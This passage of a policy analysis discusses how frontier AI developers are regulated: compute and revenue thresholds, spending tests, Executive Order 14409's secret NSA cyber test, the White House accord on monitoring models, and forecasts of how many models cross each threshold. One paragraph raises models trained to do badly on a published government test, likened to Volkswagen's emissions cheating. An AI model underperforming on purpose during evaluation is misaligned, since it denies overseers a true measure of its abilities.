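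The opposite danger is an official with too much power over a company. In a dispute about one model, the developer risks losing or delaying only that model. A supervisor who is unhappy with the whole company can also make trouble for its other products, and the company may give in to a poorly justified demand to avoid that. American banking law suggests that the range of penalties matters. Regulators once had few options between friendly advice and closing a bank, which made them reluctant to act, so Congress gave them the power to issue specific orders in 1966 and to impose fines in 1978.

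Two features of bank supervision would be hard to reproduce for AI. Banks have detailed capital rules, and Tarullo thinks supervisors should protect the level of safety those rules are meant to achieve without secretly raising it. AI has no comparable rules, so supervisors would have to decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. The federal bank regulators fund themselves and have traditionally had some independence from the president, although Tarullo doubts that this independence will last. CAISI, the obvious candidate to supervise AI developers, is part of the Commerce Department, so a developer would have to trust the current administration as well as the official assigned to it.

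### Why legislators combine compute with revenue

The state laws that pair 10^26 operations with $500 million in revenue combine both approaches. Compute is a rough guide to what a model might be able to do, and revenue is a rough guide to how much paperwork its developer can afford. Bommasani and colleagues suggest revenue or staff numbers as ways to protect start-ups, but they warn against relying on general measures of company size, which could miss a small but influential developer such as China's DeepSeek and cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. They don't think compute should be used alone either.

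A supermarket chain with $40 billion in revenue might use 10^24 operations to train a model for managing its stock. A law based only on revenue would cover the chain. The state laws would not, because the training used only a hundredth of their compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would also exclude it, unless it spent more than $1 billion on frontier research.

A start-up with $30 million in revenue might train one model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which would cost about $280 million in rented chips. Under the state laws, it would have only the lighter duties of a frontier developer. It would not have to write a safety framework, and it could not be fined for failing to publish or report. If its total research spending was $600 million that year and it planned to spend no more the next year, the Carnegie test would not cover it at all.

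Legislators meant the state laws to cover companies such as a laboratory with $5 billion in revenue and a model trained with 10^27 operations. That laboratory meets both the revenue and compute tests, so it has all the duties in those laws, including the yearly audit in Illinois.

The combination still leaves out some companies that a spending test would include. A technology company could train fifteen models with 5 × 10^25 operations each, spend just over $1 billion on chips, and still not count as a frontier developer under state law. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept mixed triggers as a sensible intermediate step, but this gap is one reason they would rather base regulation on the company.

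### Newcomers and corporate structure

Revenue is a poor guide to how much a young company can spend. If investors gave a start-up $3 billion, it could train a model as large as the market leaders' while selling almost nothing, and its duties under the state laws would remain light. Even if its sales then rose sharply, the heavier duties would not apply until the next calendar year, because the laws use the previous year's revenue.

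A spending test deals with most of this. A single run of 10^27 operations costs about $1.4 billion, which would be enough to put a developer over the threshold. Anthropic's June proposal already offers research spending as an alternative to revenue, and a state could amend its law to do the same. But legislators would have to decide how to check the spending figure. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI policy to warn that a law may achieve little if companies alone decide whether it applies to them.

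Regulating large developers as companies does not help with a newcomer that builds a dangerous model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if such models spread well beyond the largest companies. They would invest heavily in protecting infrastructure from attack, and they argue that the leading developers would still need special oversight because their models would pose new or greater risks. That is a reasonable defence of regulating the leaders, but there is still a good case for keeping some duties that depend on the model alone.

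Companies might also try to avoid regulation by reorganising. A parent company with three laboratories, each spending $400 million a year, could claim that none of them reaches $1 billion. Courts and regulators have dealt with similar evasion in banking, bankruptcy and employment law by looking at who controls the businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to be easier in AI, where so few companies could be at the frontier that an evasive reorganisation would be obvious. The state laws already combine the revenue of affiliated companies, and Ball's bill does the same for research spending.

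Ball's bill treats a 25 percent share of the voting interests as control, which could produce odd results. If a large technology company owned 26 percent of a small laboratory, the company's research spending would count towards the laboratory's total, and the laboratory might have to publish a full safety framework. If the stake were 24 percent, the laboratory might not have to, unless the company controlled it in some other way. Companies would also have a reason to label research as product development, or to argue that a project wasn't aiming at human-level reasoning. Auditors are used to arguments about how to classify spending, but have less experience judging what a research project is meant to achieve.

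## The case for voluntary standards and case-by-case review

A legislature that adopts a compute threshold or a spending test has to decide in advance which developers to watch, and its choice stands until the law changes. The Trump administration and its allies would rather let developers set their own safety standards and have officials step in when a particular model threatens national security.

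In the White House executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), President Trump called Biden's AI policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry." The administration later proposed that Congress override state AI laws without creating any new regulatory body, according to a summary in the AGORA policy database, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

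David Sacks has made the fullest public argument for this view. He is a venture capitalist who was the White House's "AI czar" until spring 2026 and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council. He accepts that some models are dangerous. In June, he said Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, was at the level of a cyber weapon, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026). But he opposes making developers wait for permission.

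### A queue for every new model

By July 2026, the heads of two leading developers had proposed something close to a permission system. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block releases, like the regulator that certifies aircraft. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, preferred an industry-funded body under federal oversight, modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, frontier models would have to pass the body's tests before deployment in the United States.

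Sacks called this "a DMV for AI," after the state Departments of Motor Vehicles, licensing offices that Americans associate with long waits. He predicted that models would queue for testing and approval while China, which would not adopt the same constraints, caught up (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). On a podcast quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), he said that the federal regulators of aircraft and medicines take years to approve new products.

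Suppose developers submit three models a month but a testing office can review only two. After a year, twelve models will be waiting, and the last of them will wait six months. Sacks told Fox Business that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so a six-month delay could use up most of that lead.

This argument is serious against licensing but much weaker against the compute thresholds that legislators have adopted. None of the state laws makes a developer wait for an official's approval before releasing a model. Even under licensing, the wait would depend on how many testers the government hired and which models needed approval. Only a few companies train frontier models, but they update them often, and the wait could grow if every update needed a new review. A developer could also use a finished model in its own research while waiting to sell it, unless the law restricted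 that too, as Amodei's November proposals would.

Kahn answers the point about China by noting that it already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. That shows China is willing to regulate AI, but a labelling rule doesn't delay a frontier model for months. His other example, that the United States regulated nuclear material fairly strictly throughout the Cold War and still won, is a closer comparison.

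### Who benefits from the rules

Sacks also accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to serve their own interests. In October 2025, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* (2025), he wrote that the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." In his account, Anthropic exaggerates the dangers of AI so that governments will adopt strict rules that it can afford to follow and its smaller competitors can't. Such rules would hurt start-ups and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

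The economic reasoning is sound within limits. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column that sides with Sacks, points out that an audit is a fixed cost. A $2 million audit would cost 0.01 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 10 percent for a start-up with $20 million. The column also cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years without approving a new major carrier.

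Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller rivals, usually by exempting developers with low revenue, cheap training runs or less capable models. The Illinois audit requirement supports this answer because it applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A $2 million audit would cost each of them less than 0.4 percent of its revenue.

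Even if small companies are exempt, large ones can still influence the people who check them. Amodei named METR, a group that evaluates AI models, as a possible outside evaluator, but Sacks argues that it is too closely connected to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent. A law can forbid an auditor from having a financial interest in the developer, as Illinois does, but it's harder to write a rule about friendships, former colleagues and shared donors.

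### Leaving safety to the developers

When Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for slower AI development in September, Sacks told them to go ahead and slow down. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that their companies were so far ahead of everyone else that they could slow frontier development themselves, without a new approval process or an exemption from competition law. "If you can't control it, then don't do it," he said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

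He thinks companies already have good reasons to be careful. A developer whose model enabled a damaging cyberattack could face enormous product-liability claims, and customers avoid models that behave unpredictably. Liability has an advantage over a compute threshold because it depends on the harm a model causes rather than its size, so legislators don't have to guess which models will be dangerous.

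But courts award damages after the harm, and nobody can collect more from a company than it has. A developer close to bankruptcy might take a risk that a richer one would refuse. Sacks's advice to slow down is also harder to follow than he suggests. If Anthropic slows down alone, OpenAI can overtake it. If the two agree to slow down together, they may violate competition law, as the Townhall column defending Sacks acknowledges.

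In November, Sacks raised a different objection to approval systems. According to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), he predicted that Democrats would create a federal AI department whose officials would withhold approval until developers suppressed what the officials considered misinformation. None of the compute-threshold laws described earlier gives officials this power. Still, anyone who can delay a valuable product can demand unrelated favours, whether they run an informal security review or a licensing department.

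### Executive Order 14409

The administration put its approach into practice on June 2, 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a signing ceremony because of his concerns about a similar policy, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026).

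Much of the order deals with defence against hackers. It gave agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse through which government and industry could find software flaws and distribute fixes. It also directed the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. These measures fit the administration's general view because they make attacks harder without restricting what developers may build.

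The section on frontier models gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model." The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the deadline as August 1. The director of the National Security Agency makes the coverage decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the federal cyber-defence agency and others. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has a say in designing the overall system, but the director doesn't have to consult it about coverage. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that this leaves the decision with an intelligence agency instead of a civilian regulator.

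The officials also had to work with developers on a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early. The order is meant to help operators of critical infrastructure protect themselves. If a new model can find security flaws in a hospital's software, the hospital can fix them before criminals get the same model.

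Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to the other trusted partners, though people often describe them as a period before public release. A company that planned to supply those partners on October 1 and the public on November 1 could give the model to the government on September 1, two months before the public got it.

The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for new models, so developers can decline to take part. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that they can't opt out of the NSA's benchmarking, but the order doesn't explain how the agency would test an unreleased model that a developer refused to share.

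The order also preserves all the powers agencies already had. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls in a way that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Officials can therefore respond quickly to a threat no legislature foresaw, which is the best argument for reviewing models case by case. But a company deciding whether to join a voluntary framework also has to consider what those officials might do if it refuses.

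### What the companies heard in August

The White House announced on August 3 that it had completed the framework on time but would not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials discussed it with leading developers the next day. Outsiders know about the framework largely from press reports such as Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

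By these accounts, the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies are supposed to submit models that are nearly ready for release. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, and even the developer's employees may have limited access.

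Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, including the Chinese models that worry Washington most, such as those from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Small American developers of open-weight models may face fewer obstacles as a result, but they may also lose customers who prefer a model the government has reviewed. An arrangement with no compute threshold could therefore favour the largest companies, much as Sacks fears legislation would.

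Some of the criticism comes from people who generally oppose regulation. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" that could be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. Biden's order at least specified the number of operations that triggered a developer's duties.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

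On September 29, Trump and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a one-page agreement that the administration calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of the text, which is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities."

Each company promises four layers of controls and audits. It will monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and prevent them from hacking into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will check them again. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all these people and make sure the company fixes any problems.

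The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that turning the commitments into "laws or regulations" might eventually make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding." Sacks welcomed it as a sign that companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

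The promises may have some legal force. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break them. If a developer publicly promised to hire an independent auditor and never did, the commission could argue that the developer had deceived its customers. It would be harder to prove that a developer's internal controls were not "robust," because the accord doesn't define the word. The accord also doesn't name a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* (2026) notes.

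The Cato Institute likes this flexibility, which lets companies change their methods as models change and choose specialist auditors without waiting for the government to license them. It is less happy about what the accord leaves out. The accord does not cover new developers that have not signed it. It is also unclear whether a good audit would protect a company from punishment, and whether the government would limit itself to lawsuits or also use tools such as export controls.

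Six rivals cooperated when they signed the accord, but signing required little change from them. Developers already tested their own models and published safety assessments, and some already used outside evaluators. A better test of the accord will be whether a company delays a profitable release because its auditor or board committee objects.

### A secret test or a public number

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model that is excellent at breaking into company networks. A public limit of 10^26 misses it, but a good test of hacking ability should catch it. The same limit covers a video generator trained with 2 × 10^26 operations that can't hack at all, which the test should clear. If the government is worried about hacking, testing for it is more accurate than counting operations.

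But the test in the order measures only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking might never qualify as covered, whereas a compute threshold is a rough guide to many dangers. Testers can also underestimate a model if they don't give it the right tools or enough time, and outside researchers can't check a classified test for such mistakes.

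A public compute threshold is far more predictable than case-by-case review, both for developers and for their investors. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) argues that a developer should be able to predict before training ends whether the government will review its model. The order partly makes up for the lack of a a public threshold by letting developers ask officials about unfinished models. This probably works better for a company that already talks to the NSA than for a start-up that doesn't know which officials to contact.

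Officials can revise a secret test much faster than a legislature can amend a threshold. If hackers discover a new technique, the NSA could start testing for it the same week. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) reads the instruction to "maintain" the benchmark as a sign that it should change with the technology. But because the test is secret, the NSA could also lower the bar for one company's model or raise it for another's without outsiders finding out.

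The two approaches differ most on appeals. A developer in Europe can try to persuade the Commission that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and an American court could examine computing records to decide whether a model crossed 10^26 operations. Executive Order 14409, however, creates no rights that a company can enforce against the government. The events of June also gave companies reason to doubt that they could leave the order's process without consequences, which weakens the defense that they don't need appeals because they are free to leave.

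De Mooy proposes three safeguards: written reasons for each decision, an appeal to a different authority, and automatic release when the time limit expires unless officials cite a specific legal power to continue the restriction. These would reduce the government's flexibility, but officials could still act quickly in a real emergency if they explained themselves afterwards.

### Whether to publish the standard

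Companies can't follow a standard they can't read. A developer that wanted to stay below the NSA's threshold might remove hacking material from its training data, but it wouldn't know how much to remove. A bank that built its customer service on a new model couldn't judge how likely the government was to restrict the model. In Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objects to governing such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules."

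The best argument against publication is that attackers would learn from a detailed test which techniques the government fears most and perhaps which defences it considers weak. Developers could also train their models to do badly on it. An apparent reader comment under Marcus's *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI* (2026) compares this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. The administration may have had such reasons, but Fortune found it unclear why the framework was secret.

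These concerns justify hiding the test questions, but not necessarily the standard. De Mooy points out that the American government published the key lengths at which encryption products needed export review but kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could similarly announce that they will review any model able to break into a well-defended company network without human help, and keep secret the networks they use for testing. They could also use a public compute threshold to decide which models to test and a secret test to decide what happens next. That would resemble Heim and Koessler's proposed two-stage design, with the intelligence agencies in charge of the second stage.

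The order that called for the framework is public, but the framework was still unpublished on September 9. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups urged Trump that day to release it and asked that the government develop it in the open.

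## Whether training compute still picks out the models governments worry about

Officials who use a public compute threshold to decide which models to test need it to separate dangerous models from harmless ones reasonably well. If it covers many harmless models, their developers will resent the paperwork. If it misses a dangerous one, officials may discover the danger late and resort to emergency powers. Both errors can grow even if the law stays the same, because the kind of model developers can train with a fixed number of operations keeps changing.

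### Why a fixed threshold drifts

If researchers found more efficient ways to train, so that the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 3.3 × 10^25 in one year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. A developer could then train a model with that ability without reaching any of the American thresholds, and about five weeks later the compute needed would fall below the European threshold too. At the rental prices used earlier, the training run would cost about $16 million after two years instead of $140 million, even if chips got no cheaper.

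The true rate is uncertain. Longterm Wiki credits Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the size and abilities of AI models, with an estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 6 to 12 months. Over two years, that would cut the compute needed for the same ability to between 6 × 10^24 and 2.5 × 10^25 operations, so a model with that ability might or might not still exceed the EU threshold.

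In particular cases, the compute needed to match an older model can appear to fall much faster. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. Eighteen months later, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks, according to Dean Ball's essay in Hyperdimensional, *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/29 of the estimate for GPT-4. But matching an older model on selected benchmarks is easier than matching it at everything, so the comparison probably overstates the fall.

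Developers can also improve a small model through distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger model. The small model picks up some of the stronger model's abilities with much less training. The stronger model might have taken 5 × 10^26 operations and the new one 5 × 10^24. The EU recital counts the operations spent generating the outputs, but these may be few compared with what it took to train the stronger model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a smaller version of a larger general-purpose model still counts as general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The EU's basic duties therefore apply to the smaller version, but being classed as general-purpose doesn't put it over the threshold of 10^25 operations.

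Developers have also shifted effort to the training that follows pre-training. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers had assumed bigger pre-training runs would remain the main route to better models. By then, several leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs, while "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering, kept improving. Ball thought OpenAI's first two reasoning models would probably not have been covered by California's SB 1047, a bill written for the next generation of models.

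Reasoning models also use more computation each time they answer, and none of the thresholds counts that. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests, using illustrative figures, that an ability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers straight away might need only 10^24 in one that reasons longer or makes many attempts. A model with a 2 percent chance of breaking into a network on each attempt has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts, with no change in its training compute. The world's capacity for such work is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

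Spreading a training run over several data centres doesn't change its total compute, but it makes the total harder for outsiders to check, because the owner of one site may see only part of the run. This kind of training is difficult to do well because the sites must keep billions of constantly changing parameters in step, and the speed of light in the cables between them limits how quickly they can do so. Large companies want it anyway, partly because it is easier to find two gigawatts of electricity in each of five places than ten gigawatts in one. Outside checks were already weak, since the EU, the United States and Britain have no independent technical way to verify the compute figures that developers report (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

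More generally, any rule that counts some computation and ignores the rest gives developers a reason to shift work into the part it ignores.

### How many models are over each threshold

Better algorithms let developers train models with dangerous abilities using less compute than a threshold specifies. At the same time, more models are exceeding the threshold because chips are getting cheaper and budgets are growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) tries to forecast how many models will do so.

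The forecast starts with the total computing power used for AI, which it projects will grow about 4.1-fold a year. It assumes that 40 percent of that compute will go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. It divides the training share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest took about 90 percent of all training compute. Because the size of the largest run is unknown, the forecast runs 1,000 simulations in which that run's share of the year's total varies from about 5 to 50 percent.

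The table shows their median forecasts for the cumulative number of models, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| Threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |

When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020 through 2023, the actual counts all fell within the predicted ranges. This is a fairly weak test because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. Another forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), projected about 30 models over 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across scenarios) and 235 by 2030 (61 to 528). The two forecasts roughly agree for 2026, but both rely on Epoch AI's database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

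Epoch AI's latest count, which runs to mid-2025, lists 33 models over 10^25, about halfway between Kumar and Manning's figure of 23 for the end of 2024 and their forecast for the end of 2025. Only two of the listed models have estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26). Several others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, are listed without an estimate, so the true number over 10^26 may have been higher.

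Evidence from 2026 is patchier. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the coming months, which fits the forecast of 32 models crossing during the year. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AIAL, 2026) gives a rough idea of the wider market. By August 7, AIAL had found 39 of the training-data summaries that EU law requires for general-purpose models, and thought another 20 were missing. Those 59 models include some far below 10^25 and exclude older models whose developers have until 2027 to publish theirs.

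Chip sales also give a partial check on the forecast. Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is slower than 4.1-fold, but Kumar and Manning also expected a rising share of the world's chips to go to AI work. The slower growth makes the lower half of their ranges look somewhat more likely.

The number of models with legal duties may differ from these counts. Some Chinese models never reach the European or American market, and it is unclear whether video generators count as general-purpose. But a company that substantially modifies someone else's model may acquire duties of its own.

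Outsiders can also misjudge which side of a threshold a model is on. When a developer publishes too little about its training, Epoch AI estimates the compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. The estimate for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4 took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a range with the American threshold in the middle. Another 22 models that it believes took less than 10^25 FLOP might have taken more.

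More covered models also mean more work for the regulator. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, 40 people at the office that enforces the EU's rules for these models work on AI safety. If the median forecast is right, there are now about two models over 10^25 for each of those 40 people, and there will be about four by the end of 2028. An overstretched office might respond slowly or treat every model alike, and either would annoy developers of harmless models.

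### Hooker's criticism and the filter defence

Sara Hooker, who headed Cohere For AI at the language-model company Cohere, argued in 2024 that compute had always been a poor guide to risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises the case. Thresholds work well in medicine or aviation, where a baby's birth weight or an aircraft's distance from an obstacle has a direct, well-documented link to harm. In AI, compute is supposed to indicate capability, and capability to indicate risk, but Hooker thinks both links are unreliable. Cleaner data, new designs and later training can improve a model without much extra compute. Risk also depends on the model's safeguards, its training data and where people use it.

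Cohere's most striking evidence is that small models often beat big ones. Its own Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. But training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. By the standard formula, training a model with 176 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens takes 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, while training one with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes almost twice as much. In some of Cohere's comparisons, the smaller model may therefore have used more compute. Cohere also warned that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds, so present risks might go unnoticed. That was a fair description of the 10^26 threshold until Grok-3 came out in February 2025, but four models in Kumar and Manning's data had already passed 10^25 by the end of 2023.

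Heim and Koessler argue that compute only has to work as a first filter, so a weak link between compute and risk is tolerable as long as few dangerous models fall below the threshold.

On that standard, compute has done better than Hooker's argument would suggest, at least for general-purpose models. The models that alarmed governments most in 2026 came from Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that spend the most on training. If leading models take roughly 10^27 operations to train, as David Sacks has said, the ones US officials restricted in June were probably far above every threshold in force. A threshold set too high therefore can't explain the emergency action.

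Developers behind the frontier also need time before they can match its abilities with training compute below the thresholds. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed ones in hacking ability by six to seven months. If compute requirements fall threefold a year, an ability that first took 10^27 operations to train would take about 5.5 × 10^26 after that delay. The requirement would stay above the American thresholds for about two years after the ability first appeared, and above the European one for about four. If requirements fell tenfold a year, those periods would shrink to about one year and two years. Distillation and the use of more compute at inference could shorten them further.

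Hooker's criticism is stronger for specialised models. Epoch AI looked for biology models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none, so a model that is dangerous only because it can design biological sequences would probably fall below every current threshold. Executive Order 14110 addressed this with a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The EU and the three states have no equivalent.

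Her argument also applies to models just above the European threshold. The Commission's guidelines, reproduced in PPC Land (2025), describe systemic risks as specific to "the most advanced" general-purpose models. In 2026, a model at 10^25 FLOP had about a hundredth of the training compute of the leading models. Its developer could reasonably ask why the law still presumes that it is among the most advanced.

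### Compute as a cost

In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, Ball argues that every developer is already looking for ways to get the same result from fewer operations, and that a compute threshold gives them one more reason to do so. The incentive is different for some American banking rules that depend on a bank's size. Most companies want to grow, so a successful bank eventually grows large enough for them to apply.

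Ball concludes that legislators face a dilemma. If they raise the threshold as the largest models grow, the law will cover only the biggest companies, which already test their models, and miss smaller ones that reach the same abilities soon afterwards with less compute. If they keep the threshold fixed, it will eventually cover much of the industry.

Events have supported Ball on the compute needed for any particular ability, but not on the total size of the leading runs. Developers have mostly used efficiency gains to train better models. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* uses Epoch AI's data to chart the compute used in the largest known training run over time, which was still growing exponentially in August 2026. This growth also weakens Caputo's suggestion that pre-training might stop mattering, although the chart doesn't show how much of it came from later training. For now, building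 the most capable model in the world takes an enormous amount of compute.

The dilemma itself is harder to resolve. Kumar and Manning's median estimate is 77 models over 10^25 at the end of 2026 and 81 models over 10^26 at the end of 2028. Raising the threshold tenfold would therefore keep the number of covered models steady for about two years, after which the legislature or regulator would have to raise it again. Meanwhile, the abilities that justified the old threshold would require less and less compute.

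### Ways to repair a threshold

The easiest fix is to change the threshold, but experts disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Ansari's paper on hardware reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 operations and reviewing it periodically. On the median forecast, that would have reduced the number of models over the threshold at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. People who worry most about catastrophe tend to want lower thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which specify compute thresholds. Those four would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, and three of them would also license or monitor smaller runs, one starting at 10^22.

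SB 1047's $100 million cost test would have made the adjustment automatic. At the prices used earlier, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations today and would buy about 7 × 10^26 in seven years, so the cost test would eventually replace 10^26 operations as the effective threshold. This would protect start-ups, but it would also exempt more models with dangerous abilities, because those abilities need less compute each year.

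Legislators can also count compute from more stages of training toward the threshold. The EU recital and the state laws already include later stages, which deals with much of the shift to reinforcement learning. One of the treaty proposals adds a separate ceiling of 10^23 operations for training done after the first phase. A separate ceiling would cover a company that heavily retrains an existing model, even if it did none of the original training. Compute used to run a model after release is much harder to include, because it depends on what customers do and has no final total.

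Regulators could also define the threshold relative to the largest model. Under Kumar and Manning's version, a regulator would look at the largest training run so far and, for the next three months, apply the rules to any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. They expect this to cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a range of 6 to 35, so the regulator could plan its staffing. Epoch AI's database uses a simpler moving definition, counting a model as "frontier" if it is one of the five largest by training compute when it comes out.

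A relative threshold would keep the law from covering more and more of the industry, but a developer's duties would depend on what its rivals had built. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest training run. If that run used 10^27 operations, the rules begin at 10^26. If a competitor then trains a model with 5 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26, and a new model trained with 2 × 10^26 is exempt even though it is as dangerous as it would have been a month earlier. Kumar and Manning accept that the approach makes sense only if the risk comes from being near the front. The regulator would also need accurate figures from every leading developer, since Epoch AI's least certain estimates could be off by a factor of 30.

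Capability tests avoid most of these problems, but for the reasons given earlier they work better alongside a compute threshold than instead of one. User numbers are a poor guide to the dangers that worried governments in 2026, because a law that counted users would rank a dangerous model with restricted access below an ordinary chatbot. For example, Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* describes how Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected partners because of its hacking ability.

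The EU has adopted several of these repairs, at least on paper. Developers can contest its presumption, and the Commission can designate smaller models with equivalent capabilities or impact. Article 51, as published on ai-act-law.eu, also directs the Commission to amend the threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that doesn't require rewriting the AI Act. The article contains no formula or timetable for these changes.

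Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold in 2025 to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission had made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year, but had given lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi found that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change. Ansari's September paper lists the threshold as 10^25.

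That order of priorities seems backwards. A higher threshold would ease the burden on developers of older and smaller models, but it would also make the Commission rely more on its power to designate dangerous models below the threshold. Without clear criteria, developers would struggle to predict when the Commission might use that power, and designation could resemble the discretionary American reviews that a public threshold was meant to avoid.

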